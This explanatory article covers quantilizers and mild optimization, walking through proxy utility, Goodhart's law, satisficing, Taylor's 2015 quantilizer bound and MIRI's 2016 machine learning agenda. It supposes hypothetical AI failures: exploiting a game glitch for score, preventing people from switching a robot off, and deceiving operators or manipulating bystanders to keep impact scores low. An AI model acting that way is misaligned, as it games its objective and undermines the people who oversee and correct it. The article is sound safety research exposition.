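# Quantilizers and mild optimization in MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda

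## Why maximizing a flawed objective is a problem, and what had been tried by 2014

Mild optimization is the problem of building an artificial agent that pursues its goal well enough and then stops, without searching for extreme ways to score higher. One proposed answer is a quantilizer, a decision rule that picks at random among the better actions in a trusted distribution, whereas an ordinary agent would take the single best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe. In 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed mild optimization as one of eight open research topics. Both ideas respond to an older problem with the standard model of a rational agent.

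### Expected utility and proxy utility

In the standard model an agent has a set of available actions, a probability for each outcome that an action might lead to, and a utility function $U$ that assigns every outcome a number. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

An expected-utility maximizer always takes the action for which this sum is highest. A plan with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 9, so the maximizer prefers it to a guaranteed outcome worth 8. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that this rule is incomplete because it doesn't specify which actions count as available or what "would happen" if the agent took an action that it will not take. Those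 are questions for decision theory, and answering them would not fix the problem with $U$.

Nobody knows how to write a utility function that covers everything people care about, so designers can only supply a proxy utility, a score that approximates what they want. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the quantilizer, gives the example of a maximizer that is assigned to make money on the stock market and has a utility function that doesn't account for market crashes. If the agent causes a crash while making money, the crash is a hidden cost, which is harm that an action causes but the proxy utility does not count.

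Small errors in the score can lead to large losses. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. Each train can go straight on or turn. Turning one train wastes time, and turning both makes them collide.

| Final state | Value to people | Proxy utility |
|---|---|---|
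| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is exactly right about three states out of four. Someone who set the switches by tossing coins would get an average value of 0.5 and crash the trains one time in four, whereas the maximizer crashes them every time. If the proxy's one error had instead been to score "only train 2 turns" at 0.2 when its true value was 0.7, the maximizer would have sent both trains straight on and the error would have done no harm. A maximizer tends to choose actions that the proxy overestimates, so the errors that govern its behaviour are the ones that make a bad action look good.

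Maximizing is the limit of increasing optimizing power, and in the junction example the harm appears before that limit is reached. Cross and colleagues use a "Boltzmann optimizer", which multiplies the starting probability of each state by $e^{k g(x)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here $g(x)$ is the proxy score and $k$ is the amount of optimizing power. With all four states equally likely at the start, the average proxy score is 0.75 and the average human value is 0.50. At $k = 10$, the average proxy score rises to 0.96, but the chance of a crash is 70% and the average human value falls to 0.26. At $k = 50$, the chance of a crash is 99% and the average human value is close to zero.

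Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy can be catastrophic even if it is wrong about only one state, meaning that unlimited optimization of it drives human value to the lowest level available. This holds in a finite world where people rate no state as perfect and do not rate all states alike. If people do rate some states as perfect, and their ratings take at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about one more state than the number of perfect ones. A junction with twenty switches has over a million settings, and an error about one of them could be enough to make a proxy catastrophic. These results show that a disastrous proxy can pass a very strict accuracy test, but not how often real training would produce one.

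The general tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracks what people want stops tracking it once somebody optimizes for the measure. A related effect, the optimizer's curse, appears even when the score has no systematic flaw. Suppose an agent chooses among ten plans, each truly worth 50, and its estimate of each is 10 too high or 10 too low, depending on a separate coin toss. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is 1,023 in 1,024, so the agent will almost always expect 60 from the plan it chooses and get 50. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the winning plan's estimate is biased because the agent picked that plan for its high estimate. More plans to choose from, or larger errors, generally widen the gap between what the agent expects and what it gets.

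The curse leads only to disappointment in that example, because the ten plans are equally good. It becomes dangerous when the plans with inflated scores are also the harmful ones, as at the junction, and a wider search is more likely to find such plans. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that learns to play a video game by being rewarded for its score. If it finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game its programmers cared about. A weaker learner might have missed the glitch and kept playing properly, so better search can make a system worse at what its designers wanted it to do.

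Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case in hardware. In an experiment published in 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant.

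### Variables that the objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known explanation of why leaving variables out of an objective is dangerous. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing a function of $n$ variables, where the objective depends on only $k$ of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

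This happens because of trade-offs, even though a maximizer has no preference about a variable that its objective ignores. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze a model in which people care about $L$ attributes of the world, the proxy utility depends on fewer than $L$ of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. They prove that if optimization converges to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy utility and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy utility, so the state could not have been final.

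Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort and money to measure, and well-being is very hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

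An example with made-up numbers illustrates this. Each quantity has a minimum of zero, and the system starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The optimizer first uses up the slack in the constraint, then shifts resources from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement. Total utility rises until all four quantities reach 5, for a total of 20, the highest the constraint allows. But the proxy score, which counts only revenue and engagement, is just 10 at that point and can still rise. The optimizer therefore continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Total utility is then about 14.1, less than at the start and less than if the optimizer had stopped when all four quantities were at 5.

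Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a state with some attributes at their minimum need not be bad, so their first result does not by itself show that the outcome is bad. Their second theorem shows that the loss grows without limit, as the minimum value of an omitted attribute falls, if and only if the feasible states above any given level of human utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this requires that people cannot stay equally well off while one of the attributes goes to infinity.

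Neth, in a 2026 review that Cross and colleagues discuss, found the work insightful but objected that its model considers only proxies that leave out some attributes entirely. A designer might instead use a proxy that depends on every attribute but is simpler than the true objective. This is a fair point about the model's scope, but Cross and colleagues identify a condition under which some proxies that depend on every attribute are still catastrophic.

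### Caps and thresholds

If the problem is that the agent can always gain utility by doing more, an obvious fix is to cap the utility it can gain. For example, the utility could be 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car would then add nothing, so the agent seems to have no reason to go on painting cars across the galaxy.

*Mild optimization*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains why this does not work. With a utility of 1 or 0, the expected utility of a plan is its probability of success, and an agent in an uncertain world can nearly always raise that probability a little. A maximizer prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance, however much more effort it takes, unless its utility function counts that effort. If there is always another plan that uses slightly more energy and is slightly more certain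 to succeed, the agent will use all the energy it can reach. Taylor and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips uses every resource at its disposal to make sure that it really did make 1,000 and that its sensors were not at fault when it counted. Capping the value of the outcome does not limit the effort the system puts into being sure of it.

The other repair is older and changes the decision rule instead of the utility function. The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people and other organisms choose, and later work usually cites his 1956 paper. *We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical paper critical of the idea, gives the example of selling a house. An optimizer holds out for the best possible price, while a satisficer stops searching once an offer is good enough. Defenders of satisficing have built on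 Simon's arguments that some goods can't be measured against each other and that finding the best option demands too much of the person choosing. A satisficing agent accepts any action with $EU(a) \geq t$, where $t$ is a fixed threshold.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested building AI systems that satisfice. Simon had used the idea to describe a chooser who stops early because searching is hard. Bostrom applied it to machines that should stop early even if they could easily keep searching.

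The weakness of a threshold is that it excludes only plans that are too poor. Taylor and colleagues imagine telling a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips and to accept any plan with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan the system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. That plan may well have a better than 99.9% chance of yielding 1,234,567, so the system would accept it and have no reason to look further. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw. Satisficing would work if the system reliably found easy plans before extreme ones, but nothing in the rule makes it search in that order.

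Lowering the threshold does not help either. In the pink car example, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success meets a threshold of 0.95 as well as one of 0.999, so the lower threshold only adds plans that are less likely to succeed. A satisficer might also accept a plan to turn itself into a maximizer. Unlike a cap, a threshold on expected utility therefore permits mild behaviour, but it does not require it.

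### MIRI and its agenda of 2014

MIRI set out its view of the whole field in the technical report by Soares and Fallenstein, which later writers call the agent foundations agenda. It starts from three questions: how to create an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct the mistakes that early systems will inevitably contain. Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were working on, that were relevant to safety in particular, and that people could not safely hand over to the machines.

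Four of the six research topics fall under the first question and concern the mathematics of reasoning: how an agent should model a world that includes it, make decisions, and handle uncertainty about logical facts, and how it can trust successors more intelligent than itself. The ideal behind the work on decisions was still a procedure that always finds the best available action.

The remaining two topics are two ways of dealing with a flawed objective. The first, value specification, means getting the objective right. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system tasked with curing cancer that steals resources, covers the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnaps people as test subjects. The designers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but they could not write down the second half, and a system clever enough to work out what they meant would not necessarily care about it. Soares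 and Fallenstein propose that systems learn values from examples, but they see difficulties there too. A system trained on scenes of happy people might conclude that it should produce simple animatronic figures that imitate happiness.

Error tolerance means designing the agent so that a mistake in the objective does not end in disaster. Taylor and colleagues later organized their own agenda around this pair of terms, noting that the line between the two can be blurry because people also value not being wiped out by a programmer's mistake. The 2014 agenda posed three technical problems under error tolerance: how to make an agent reason that it may be flawed and therefore accept correction (corrigibility), how to let operators switch an agent's goals without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the switch, and how to give an agent an incentive to have little impact on the world. Soares and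 Fallenstein expected simple penalties for deception or manipulation to fail, because an agent would look for behaviour that escaped the technical definition of the offence. The penalty would then be another flawed proxy. None of the three problems concerned how to make an agent search less hard.

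## The quantilizer of 2015: definition, guarantee and worked example

Taylor's proposal keeps the flawed proxy utility and changes how the agent uses it. She described the quantilizer in a forum post on 28 September 2015, according to the index on *Quantilization*, a reference page about the idea. A paper followed in November. MIRI announced it as a contribution to a workshop on AI, ethics and society at AAAI-16, the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Taylor as the paper's only author.

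The paper's motivating example is the trading agent that causes a market crash. A person given the same task would mostly trade in ordinary ways and would very rarely do anything that crashes the market. Taylor proposes using such ordinary behaviour to limit the agent. The agent draws from a trusted distribution, called the base distribution, which gives each action a probability and which the designers assume is safe on average.

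In its announcement, MIRI suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to take it. The agent would then be a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose its goal is to lower cancer rates. A plan that works by raising the rate of some other fatal disease might score very well, but people would hardly ever choose it, so the quantilizer would rarely choose it either.

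### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer chooses from a finite set of actions. Each action $a$ has probability $D(a)$ under the base distribution and expected proxy utility $U(a)$. For $0 < q \leq 1$, a q-quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, ranked by $U$. A 0.01-quantilizer, for example, draws from the top 1%. If the actions are laid along a line of length 1, from lowest $U$ to highest, and each takes up a length equal to its probability, the quantilizer picks a random point in the last $q$ of the line and takes the action there.

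The formula needs a threshold $M$. This is the lowest score, among those that the actions have, for which all the actions scoring above it have a total probability of at most $q$. Call that total $p_{\text{above}}$, and let $p_{\text{tie}}$ be the total probability of the actions that score exactly $M$. The quantilizer takes action $a$ with probability

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{D(a)}{q} & \text{if } U(a) > M \\[2ex] \dfrac{D(a)}{p_{\text{tie}}}\left(1 - \dfrac{p_{\text{above}}}{q}\right) & \text{if } U(a) = M \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } U(a) < M \end{cases}$$

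The middle line deals with ties. It assigns the probability left over from the actions above the threshold to the actions at the threshold, in proportion to $D$. Taylor's post used this rule, and so does *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a mathematical study of which decision rules lead to power-seeking. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's definition and theorems but lets the designer order tied actions arbitrarily, and the theorems hold under either rule.

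At $q = 1$ the quantilizer draws from the base distribution, which is imitation. As $q$ approaches 0, it settles on the best action in the base distribution. This isn't quite the maximizer of the standard model, because a quantilizer never takes an action to which the base distribution gives zero probability, however high the score.

A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* asked whether a superintelligent system could cheat by generating thousands of trivial variations on an effective but dangerous plan, so that they crowd out everything else at the top of the ranking. The definition prevents this because it measures the top fraction by base probability, not by the number of actions. If people would carry out some version of the plan one time in a million, all the versions together have a base probability of one in a million. The agent would have to change the base distribution itself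 to gain anything.

MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, but a satisficer may take the most extreme acceptable action every time. A quantilizer must choose at random among its acceptable actions, in proportion to their probability under the base distribution. If extreme actions make up one in 100,000 of the acceptable actions, weighted by that probability, the quantilizer takes an extreme action once in 100,000 choices on average.

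### The bound on hidden cost

Taylor's safety guarantee rests on the density ratio $Q(a)/D(a)$, which is how many times more likely the agent is to take an action than the base distribution is. For a quantilizer this ratio is never more than $1/q$:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a$$

This follows from the formula above. For actions above the threshold, the two sides are equal, and for actions below it, the left side is zero. At the threshold, the leftover probability is $(q - p_{\text{above}})/q$. The actions at or above the threshold have a total base probability of at least $q$, since otherwise a lower score would have been the threshold. So $q - p_{\text{above}}$ is at most $p_{\text{tie}}$, the leftover is at most $p_{\text{tie}}/q$, and each tied action's share of it is at most $D(a)/q$.

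Now let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of an action, which the agent cannot see. Taylor's post suggests one way to define it: how much worse the action is than doing nothing, by the designers' true utility function, or zero if it is no worse. Since $c(a)$ is never negative, one can multiply both sides of the inequality by it and add up over all actions:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

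The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The same bound applies to the probability of a disaster. If $c(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ causes a market crash, and ordinary trading has a one in a million chance of causing one, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one in 10,000 chance.

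The only property of $c$ that the proof uses is that it is never negative. The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful, or why, and the proxy utility can be wrong for any of them. The designers do need a base distribution whose expected cost is low, since the bound is a multiple of that cost. Carey explains the assumption by comparing the designer to a teacher, who may leave something out of the instructions as long as the demonstrations show it properly.

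The proof also requires that costs never be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. If some actions have hidden benefits, which count as negative costs, the proof fails, and a quantilizer could lose benefits that the base distribution would have delivered. Carey later worked out what remains of the guarantee in such cases.

If the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most $k$, the bound gives a floor under what the designers can expect from the agent, counting both the score and the cost:

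$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U - c] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

Lowering $q$ here raises the expected score, because the agent draws from a higher-scoring group of actions, but it also raises the amount that the designers must subtract for hidden cost.

### A worked example

Suppose that a base distribution puts 90% of its probability on actions that score 0, 9% on actions that score 5, and almost all of the last 1% on actions that score 10. The remaining one-in-a-million probability is on an action that scores 100 but has a hidden cost of 10,000. In the stock market case, this might be the trading strategy that makes a fortune by causing a crash. These numbers are invented, but they have the features that matter: good actions are uncommon, and the disastrous action is very rare and has the highest score.

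| Agent | Chance of the disastrous action | Average score | Average hidden cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation ($q = 1$) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| $q = 0.1$ | 1 in 100,000 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| $q = 0.01$ | 1 in 10,000 | 10.0 | 1 | 9.0 |
| $q = 0.001$ | 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| $q = 0.0001$ | 1 in 100 | 10.9 | 100 | −89 |
| Maximizer | 1 in 1 | 100 | 10,000 | −9,900 |

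At $q = 0.1$ the agent no longer takes any of the actions that score 0, and it does ten times as well as imitation. At $q = 0.01$ it also stops taking those that score 5. Lowering $q$ further to 0.001 barely improves the score, because the top 0.1% of the base distribution consists almost entirely of actions that score 10. But each tenfold cut in $q$ makes the disastrous action ten times more likely, and the average hidden cost rises from 1 to 10 to 100.

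The best value in this example is $q = 0.01$. Between 0.1 and 0.01, lowering $q$ replaces actions worth 5 with actions worth 10, which outweighs the extra risk. Below 0.01, the remaining ordinary actions are all worth 10, so lowering $q$ further only raises the share of the disastrous action. At a $q$ of about 0.00105 the quantilizer is no better than imitation, and below that it is worse.

The best value of $q$ is not always an intermediate one. If all actions had the same proxy score, drawing from the top would gain nothing and imitation would be best. If the base distribution had no hidden cost, the designers could safely lower $q$ until the agent always took the best action in it. Quantilizing is useful where some actions are much better than average and fairly common, so the agent can reach them without a very low $q$.

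The hidden costs in the table are as high as the bound allows, because the whole cost lies on the action with the highest score. If it lay on some of the actions that score 0 instead, a 0.1-quantilizer would avoid it completely. Designers who do not know where the cost lies can still choose the $q$ with the highest floor. If they know that imitation has an expected hidden cost of at most 0.01, the floor is highest at $q = 0.01$. If they can only be sure that this cost is at most 0.1, the floor is highest at $q = 0.1$, where it is about 4.5, so having less trust in the base distribution leads them to choose a milder agent.

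If they can only be sure that the cost is at most 1, the floor is below zero for every $q$. Taylor covered this possibility in a second forum post, in January 2016, by letting the agent choose how likely it is to act at all. It then acts only if the best quantilizer has a guaranteed value above zero. In the same post, Taylor also interpreted the proxy utility as an estimate of true utility that doesn't overestimate much on average across the base distribution. The agent optimizes this estimate on the assumption that the errors lie wherever they would do the most harm.

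MIRI's announcement mentions "targeted-impact" quantilization, Taylor's term for a way to reduce the trade-off. The designers would require the agent to have a low impact only within some restricted domain, which might give them more of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional rise in cost.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility of all agents whose expected cost, for every cost function, is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution.

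The proof is easiest to follow as a game. A designer chooses the probability $S(a)$ that the agent takes each action $a$. An adversary sees these probabilities and then chooses the hidden cost function, which can be any function whose expected cost under the base distribution is at most $k$.

The adversary does best by putting the whole cost on the action with the highest density ratio $S(a)/D(a)$. This action has probability $D(a)$ under the base distribution, so the budget allows the adversary to give it a cost of $k/D(a)$. The agent takes it with probability $S(a)$, so the agent's expected cost is $k$ times the density ratio. The designer can therefore guarantee an expected cost of at most $k/q$ if and only if no action has a density ratio above $1/q$.

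Under that requirement, no action can have a probability above $D(a)/q$. To get the highest score, the designer gives the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then does the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This happens when the chosen actions have a total base probability of $q$, so the result is exactly the q-quantilizer.

An agent that always takes the same action does badly in this game, even if the action looks harmless. Suppose the actions scoring 10 in the worked example are 9,999 separate actions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an agent always takes one of them, its density ratio for that action is a million, so an adversary with a budget of 0.01 can put a cost of 10,000 on the action and reduce the agent's result to −9,990. A 0.01-quantilizer facing the same cost takes that action only once in 10,000 choices and loses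 an average of 1. A comment on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a forum essay on worst-case reasoning, similarly explains that a single action can meet a downward spike in utility, while choosing at random over a range of actions smooths the spikes out.

The same weakness affects an obvious alternative, subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the proxy utility and maximizing the result. The penalty pushes the agent toward a more common action, but the agent still takes a single action every time. Carey points out that if actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, every single action has zero probability under the base distribution. The adversary can then put an unlimited cost on the chosen action without using any of the budget, so the agent has no guarantee. The same is true of any agent that gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability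 under the base distribution.

Most real settings have no such adversary, and common actions that look harmless usually are. The game still matters because designers who know nothing about the cost cannot rule out the worst case, and because a search for high scores tends to find the actions that the proxy overestimates. A comment on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* argues that the optimality theorem is the important part of Taylor's work for this reason. Many methods keep an agent close to a safe way of behaving, and quantilization is the right one if the designers can identify a safe way of behaving and know nothing about the cost except that it is never negative.

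In the worked example, a designer who suspected that a score of 100 was too good to be true could do better by removing that action and drawing from the rest of the top 1%. The agent would then get 10 every time at no cost. Another comment in the same discussion proposes a general rule of this kind, which is to draw from between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top 10%. With the numbers above, half of the actions in that band score 0, so the average falls to 2.5, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary 0.1-quantilizer. Cutting off the top helps if the proxy's errors grow quickly as scores rise, and designers would need evidence of that before deciding where to cut.

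### Building one by sampling

A designer can draw $N$ actions from the base distribution, estimate the score of each, and let the agent pick at random from the best $qN$, without having to list all the possible actions. For a 0.01-quantilizer, this could mean drawing 10,000 actions and picking one of the best 100.

This procedure only approximates a quantilizer, but it keeps the full safety bound. Each of the $N$ draws is action $a$ with probability $D(a)$. Whatever the draws are, the agent picks any particular one with probability at most $1/(qN)$. Summing over the $N$ draws gives a total probability of at most $D(a)/q$ for action $a$, the same limit as before. Keeping only the best of $N$ draws, now called best-of-n sampling, satisfies the bound with $N$ in place of $1/q$.

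The approximation performs slightly worse than an exact quantilizer because an unlucky set of draws may contain too few good actions. With 10,000 draws in the worked example, about 100 will score 10, but when fewer than 100 do, some actions that score 5 get into the top group. The average result is about 8.8, compared with 9.0 for an exact 0.01-quantilizer.

A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* recommends another procedure. The agent uses a first round of samples to estimate the score that marks the top fraction $q$, then draws new actions one at a time and takes the first one that scores above the mark. This takes about $1/q$ draws for each choice. Ties make this rule dangerous. At $q = 0.001$ in the worked example, the mark is 10 and only the disastrous action scores higher, so the agent would reject every ordinary action and behave exactly like the maximizer. Accepting actions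 that equal the mark avoids this and makes the agent a 0.01-quantilizer, which is milder than the designers intended. Estimating the mark too high is harmful in the same way as rejecting ties, because it lowers the real value of $q$ without anyone noticing.

Both procedures take a lot of computation when $q$ is small. A quantilizer with a $q$ of one in a million would have to draw and evaluate about a million actions for every choice. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the problem in a comment on Taylor's 2015 post. He saw no practical algorithm that would do well in the game against an unrestricted adversary. He also saw no normal way to train a system for it, because training needs an objective that the designers can measure, and the cost function is unknown by assumption.

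Christiano proposed restricting the adversary to cost functions that a learning system could represent and find efficiently, so that the agent would not have to protect against every possible one. Designers could then train two systems side by side. One would learn to assign the costs that most reduce the agent's score, and the other would learn to score well despite them. He thought this would give a practical algorithm almost immediately and was a sensible adjustment to apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns a task from demonstrations.

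Taylor replied that sampling would work as long as $q$ was not too low, although evaluating that many samples might take a lot of resources. She also suggested a game that didn't seem to need a learned cost function. One system takes an action, and another bets at fixed odds on whether the action came from the agent or the base distribution. The second system can make money only by finding actions that the agent takes much more often than the base distribution does, so training the agent to beat it keeps the density ratio down.

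Christiano answered that he meant tasks where $1/q$ samples would be too many and the agent would have to actually search. The betting game was the kind of thing he had in mind, but he pointed out that it too protects only against learnable cost functions. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's. If the agent strongly favours some harmful kind of action that the betting system cannot distinguish from ordinary behaviour, the density ratio can be very high and training will not correct it. Taylor's bound covers that case because it holds for every cost function, including those that no learning system would find.

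Later opinions about how hard it is to build a quantilizer reflect the same distinction. One commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* thought it should be easy with a language model that imitates human text, though the results would probably be too weak to be useful. On Forethought's newsletter, a reply to a reader who had brought up Taylor's paper called training a quantilizer an open problem. Sampling from an existing model is straightforward for moderate values of $q$, but Christiano and Taylor left unsolved the problem of training a system to find very rare, high-scoring actions while keeping the guarantee.

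## Mild optimization as an open problem in the 2016 agenda

In 2016 MIRI took up the problem of how to build any system that stops once it has done its task well enough. Training a quantilizer is one case of this problem. In March, MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) listed problems he thought might be ready for technical work. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as people can. A task-based AGI does limited jobs that its users choose and doesn't make long-term plans of its own for the world.

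Yudkowsky gives the example of painting all the cars on Earth pink. The hard part is building a system that does only that. It should not fill the galaxies with tiny pink cars, paint everything that might conceivably count as a car, or choose a poisonous paint because it is cheaper. It also should not build a second AI system that paints the cars and then keeps running. Yudkowsky described five problems in detail, including mild optimization, and MIRI included all five in the programme it launched in May.

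### The launch of the programme

On 4 May 2016 MIRI announced that Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its team, would work mainly on a new research programme for at least the next year, and the rest of the time on the 2014 agenda. The 2014 agenda makes no assumption about when general AI will arrive or what it will look like. The new programme was meant for the narrower case in which techniques similar to existing machine learning are enough for general AI. Recent progress in deep learning had persuaded MIRI that this case was worth studying. MIRI also expected the work to attract collaborators from machine learning more easily than its research on logical uncertainty or game theory.

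The programme focused on task-directed AI, which MIRI described as "satisficing but not maximizing", so some kind of mildness was part of the definition of the system the team hoped to build.

The paper followed on 27 July, and Yudkowsky joined Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch as an author. MIRI now planned to split its research time about equally between the two agendas. In September MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project for a year's work on both. It was the largest grant MIRI had received up to then.

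In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the slides for an August talk, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) stated three assumptions: that future AI systems might closely resemble existing machine learning, that AGI might arrive within 20 years, and that research on task-directed AI was already useful and feasible. In the written version, which MIRI published under the same title, Taylor was "not confident that all three of these assumptions are true" but thought they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. A weaker form of the first assumption was that even if AGI looked quite different from existing machine learning, its machine learning parts might be the easiest to study now and might still matter later.

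Taylor hoped that task-directed AI would be enough to prevent global catastrophes, after which researchers could work on more ambitious systems under less time pressure. Ideally, such a system would not need much more computing power than its competitors. A quantilizer that has to draw a million actions for every choice would not meet that requirement. Taylor and colleagues also wanted solutions that would work for systems far more capable than those of 2016, so they ruled out any method that depends on the system failing to think of some strategy.

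The agenda has eight topics:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: how a classifier can notice that its training data do not settle a case, and ask a person.
2. Robust human imitation: how to train a system to imitate people who are doing complex and difficult work.
3. Informed oversight: how to make a system help people judge its work, for example by listing the books that its story borrows from.
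4. Generalizable environmental goals: how to make a system want a real sandwich in the room, when a picture of one would fool its camera.
5. Conservative concepts: how to teach a system what a screwdriver is so that it makes ordinary ones and not extremely tiny ones.
6. Impact measures: how to penalize side effects, such as tearing down the neighbours' houses for building materials.
7. Mild optimization: how to make a system stop when it has achieved its goal pretty well.
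8. Averting instrumental incentives: how to build a system that has no default incentive to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources.

Ambiguity identification, human imitation and informed oversight keep people involved in the system's decisions. MIRI intended the other five topics for situations where people cannot supervise the system closely. It hoped to combine several of these safeguards in one system, and saw the variety as a hedge in case some problems had no practical solution.

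### Three cases of trying too hard

In their section on mild optimization, Taylor and colleagues start with three systems that pursue an objective as hard as they can. One is told to make paperclips and makes as many as physically possible. Another is told to make only 1,000 and uses all its resources to make certain that it has. The third has an impact measure, which penalizes it for changing the world beyond its task. It uses all its resources to stop bystanders from noticing it during its daily work, because being noticed would count as an impact.

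These cases show that neither limiting the goal nor penalizing impact solves the problem, because each leaves the system something it can keep improving. Taylor and colleagues want a system that achieves its goal pretty well, with fairly high probability, using plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible. The open problem is to turn this intuition into a formal model of an agent that tries "as hard as necessary but no harder."

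Taylor's talk gives a simpler version. A robot that wants a sandwich in the room has a 99.9% chance of success if it walks over and makes one. Because someone might switch it off first, it could raise the chance to 99.9999% by preventing people from interfering. A mild robot would stop looking for better plans once it found one with a 99.9% chance. This approach is close to plain satisficing and has the same weakness.

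### Why a low-impact agent also needs to be mild

The usual way to build an impact measure into an agent is to subtract a penalty from its score:

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ is the score for the task, $R$ is the size of the agent's impact, and $\mu$ sets how heavily the impact counts. The task score needs a ceiling because otherwise the agent could accept an enormous impact in return for an even larger score. Calculating $R$ requires a baseline for the agent's plan. Taylor and colleagues discuss a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein in which the agent predicts a few key features of the world twice, once assuming it carries out its plan and once assuming it does nothing. $R$ is the distance between the two predictions.

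The Arbital page *Low impact* uses the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broomsticks keep multiplying and overfilling a cauldron. An agent with a working impact penalty would have a reason to fill the cauldron and leave everything else unchanged.

But an agent that maximizes $u - \mu R$ is still a maximizer. Suppose Yudkowsky's system has painted the one car it had to paint. Its task score is then close to the maximum, so nearly all its remaining gains come from reducing $R$. People who notice that the car is pink will behave a little differently, and this counts as an impact. Yudkowsky worries that an agent might alter people's brains so that they do not notice, or freeze everything within reach so that nothing changes. In a less exotic example from Taylor and colleagues, a system builds a house while trying to keep its impact low. Living in the house would affect the owner's career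 and the local economy, so the system could get a better score by keeping the owner out once the house is built.

Such results come from flaws in the measure of impact, which researchers can try to fix. Taylor and colleagues suggest using the agent's model of cause and effect to separate the consequences of the finished house, which are mostly intended, from other, mostly unintended side effects. They note that this distinction is imperfect, because if the house later collapses due to a bad design, that is an unintended consequence of the finished house.

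Yudkowsky wanted mildness because an impact measure will probably always have some flaw, and an agent that optimizes the measure less hard is less likely to find it. On the LessWrong page about mild optimization, he describes an agent that paints a car, gets the impact pretty low and then stops, without trying to improve "the twentieth decimal place of the impact". He compares this to good practice in security, where engineers try to make each part safe on its own and then design the rest of the system as if that part might fail.

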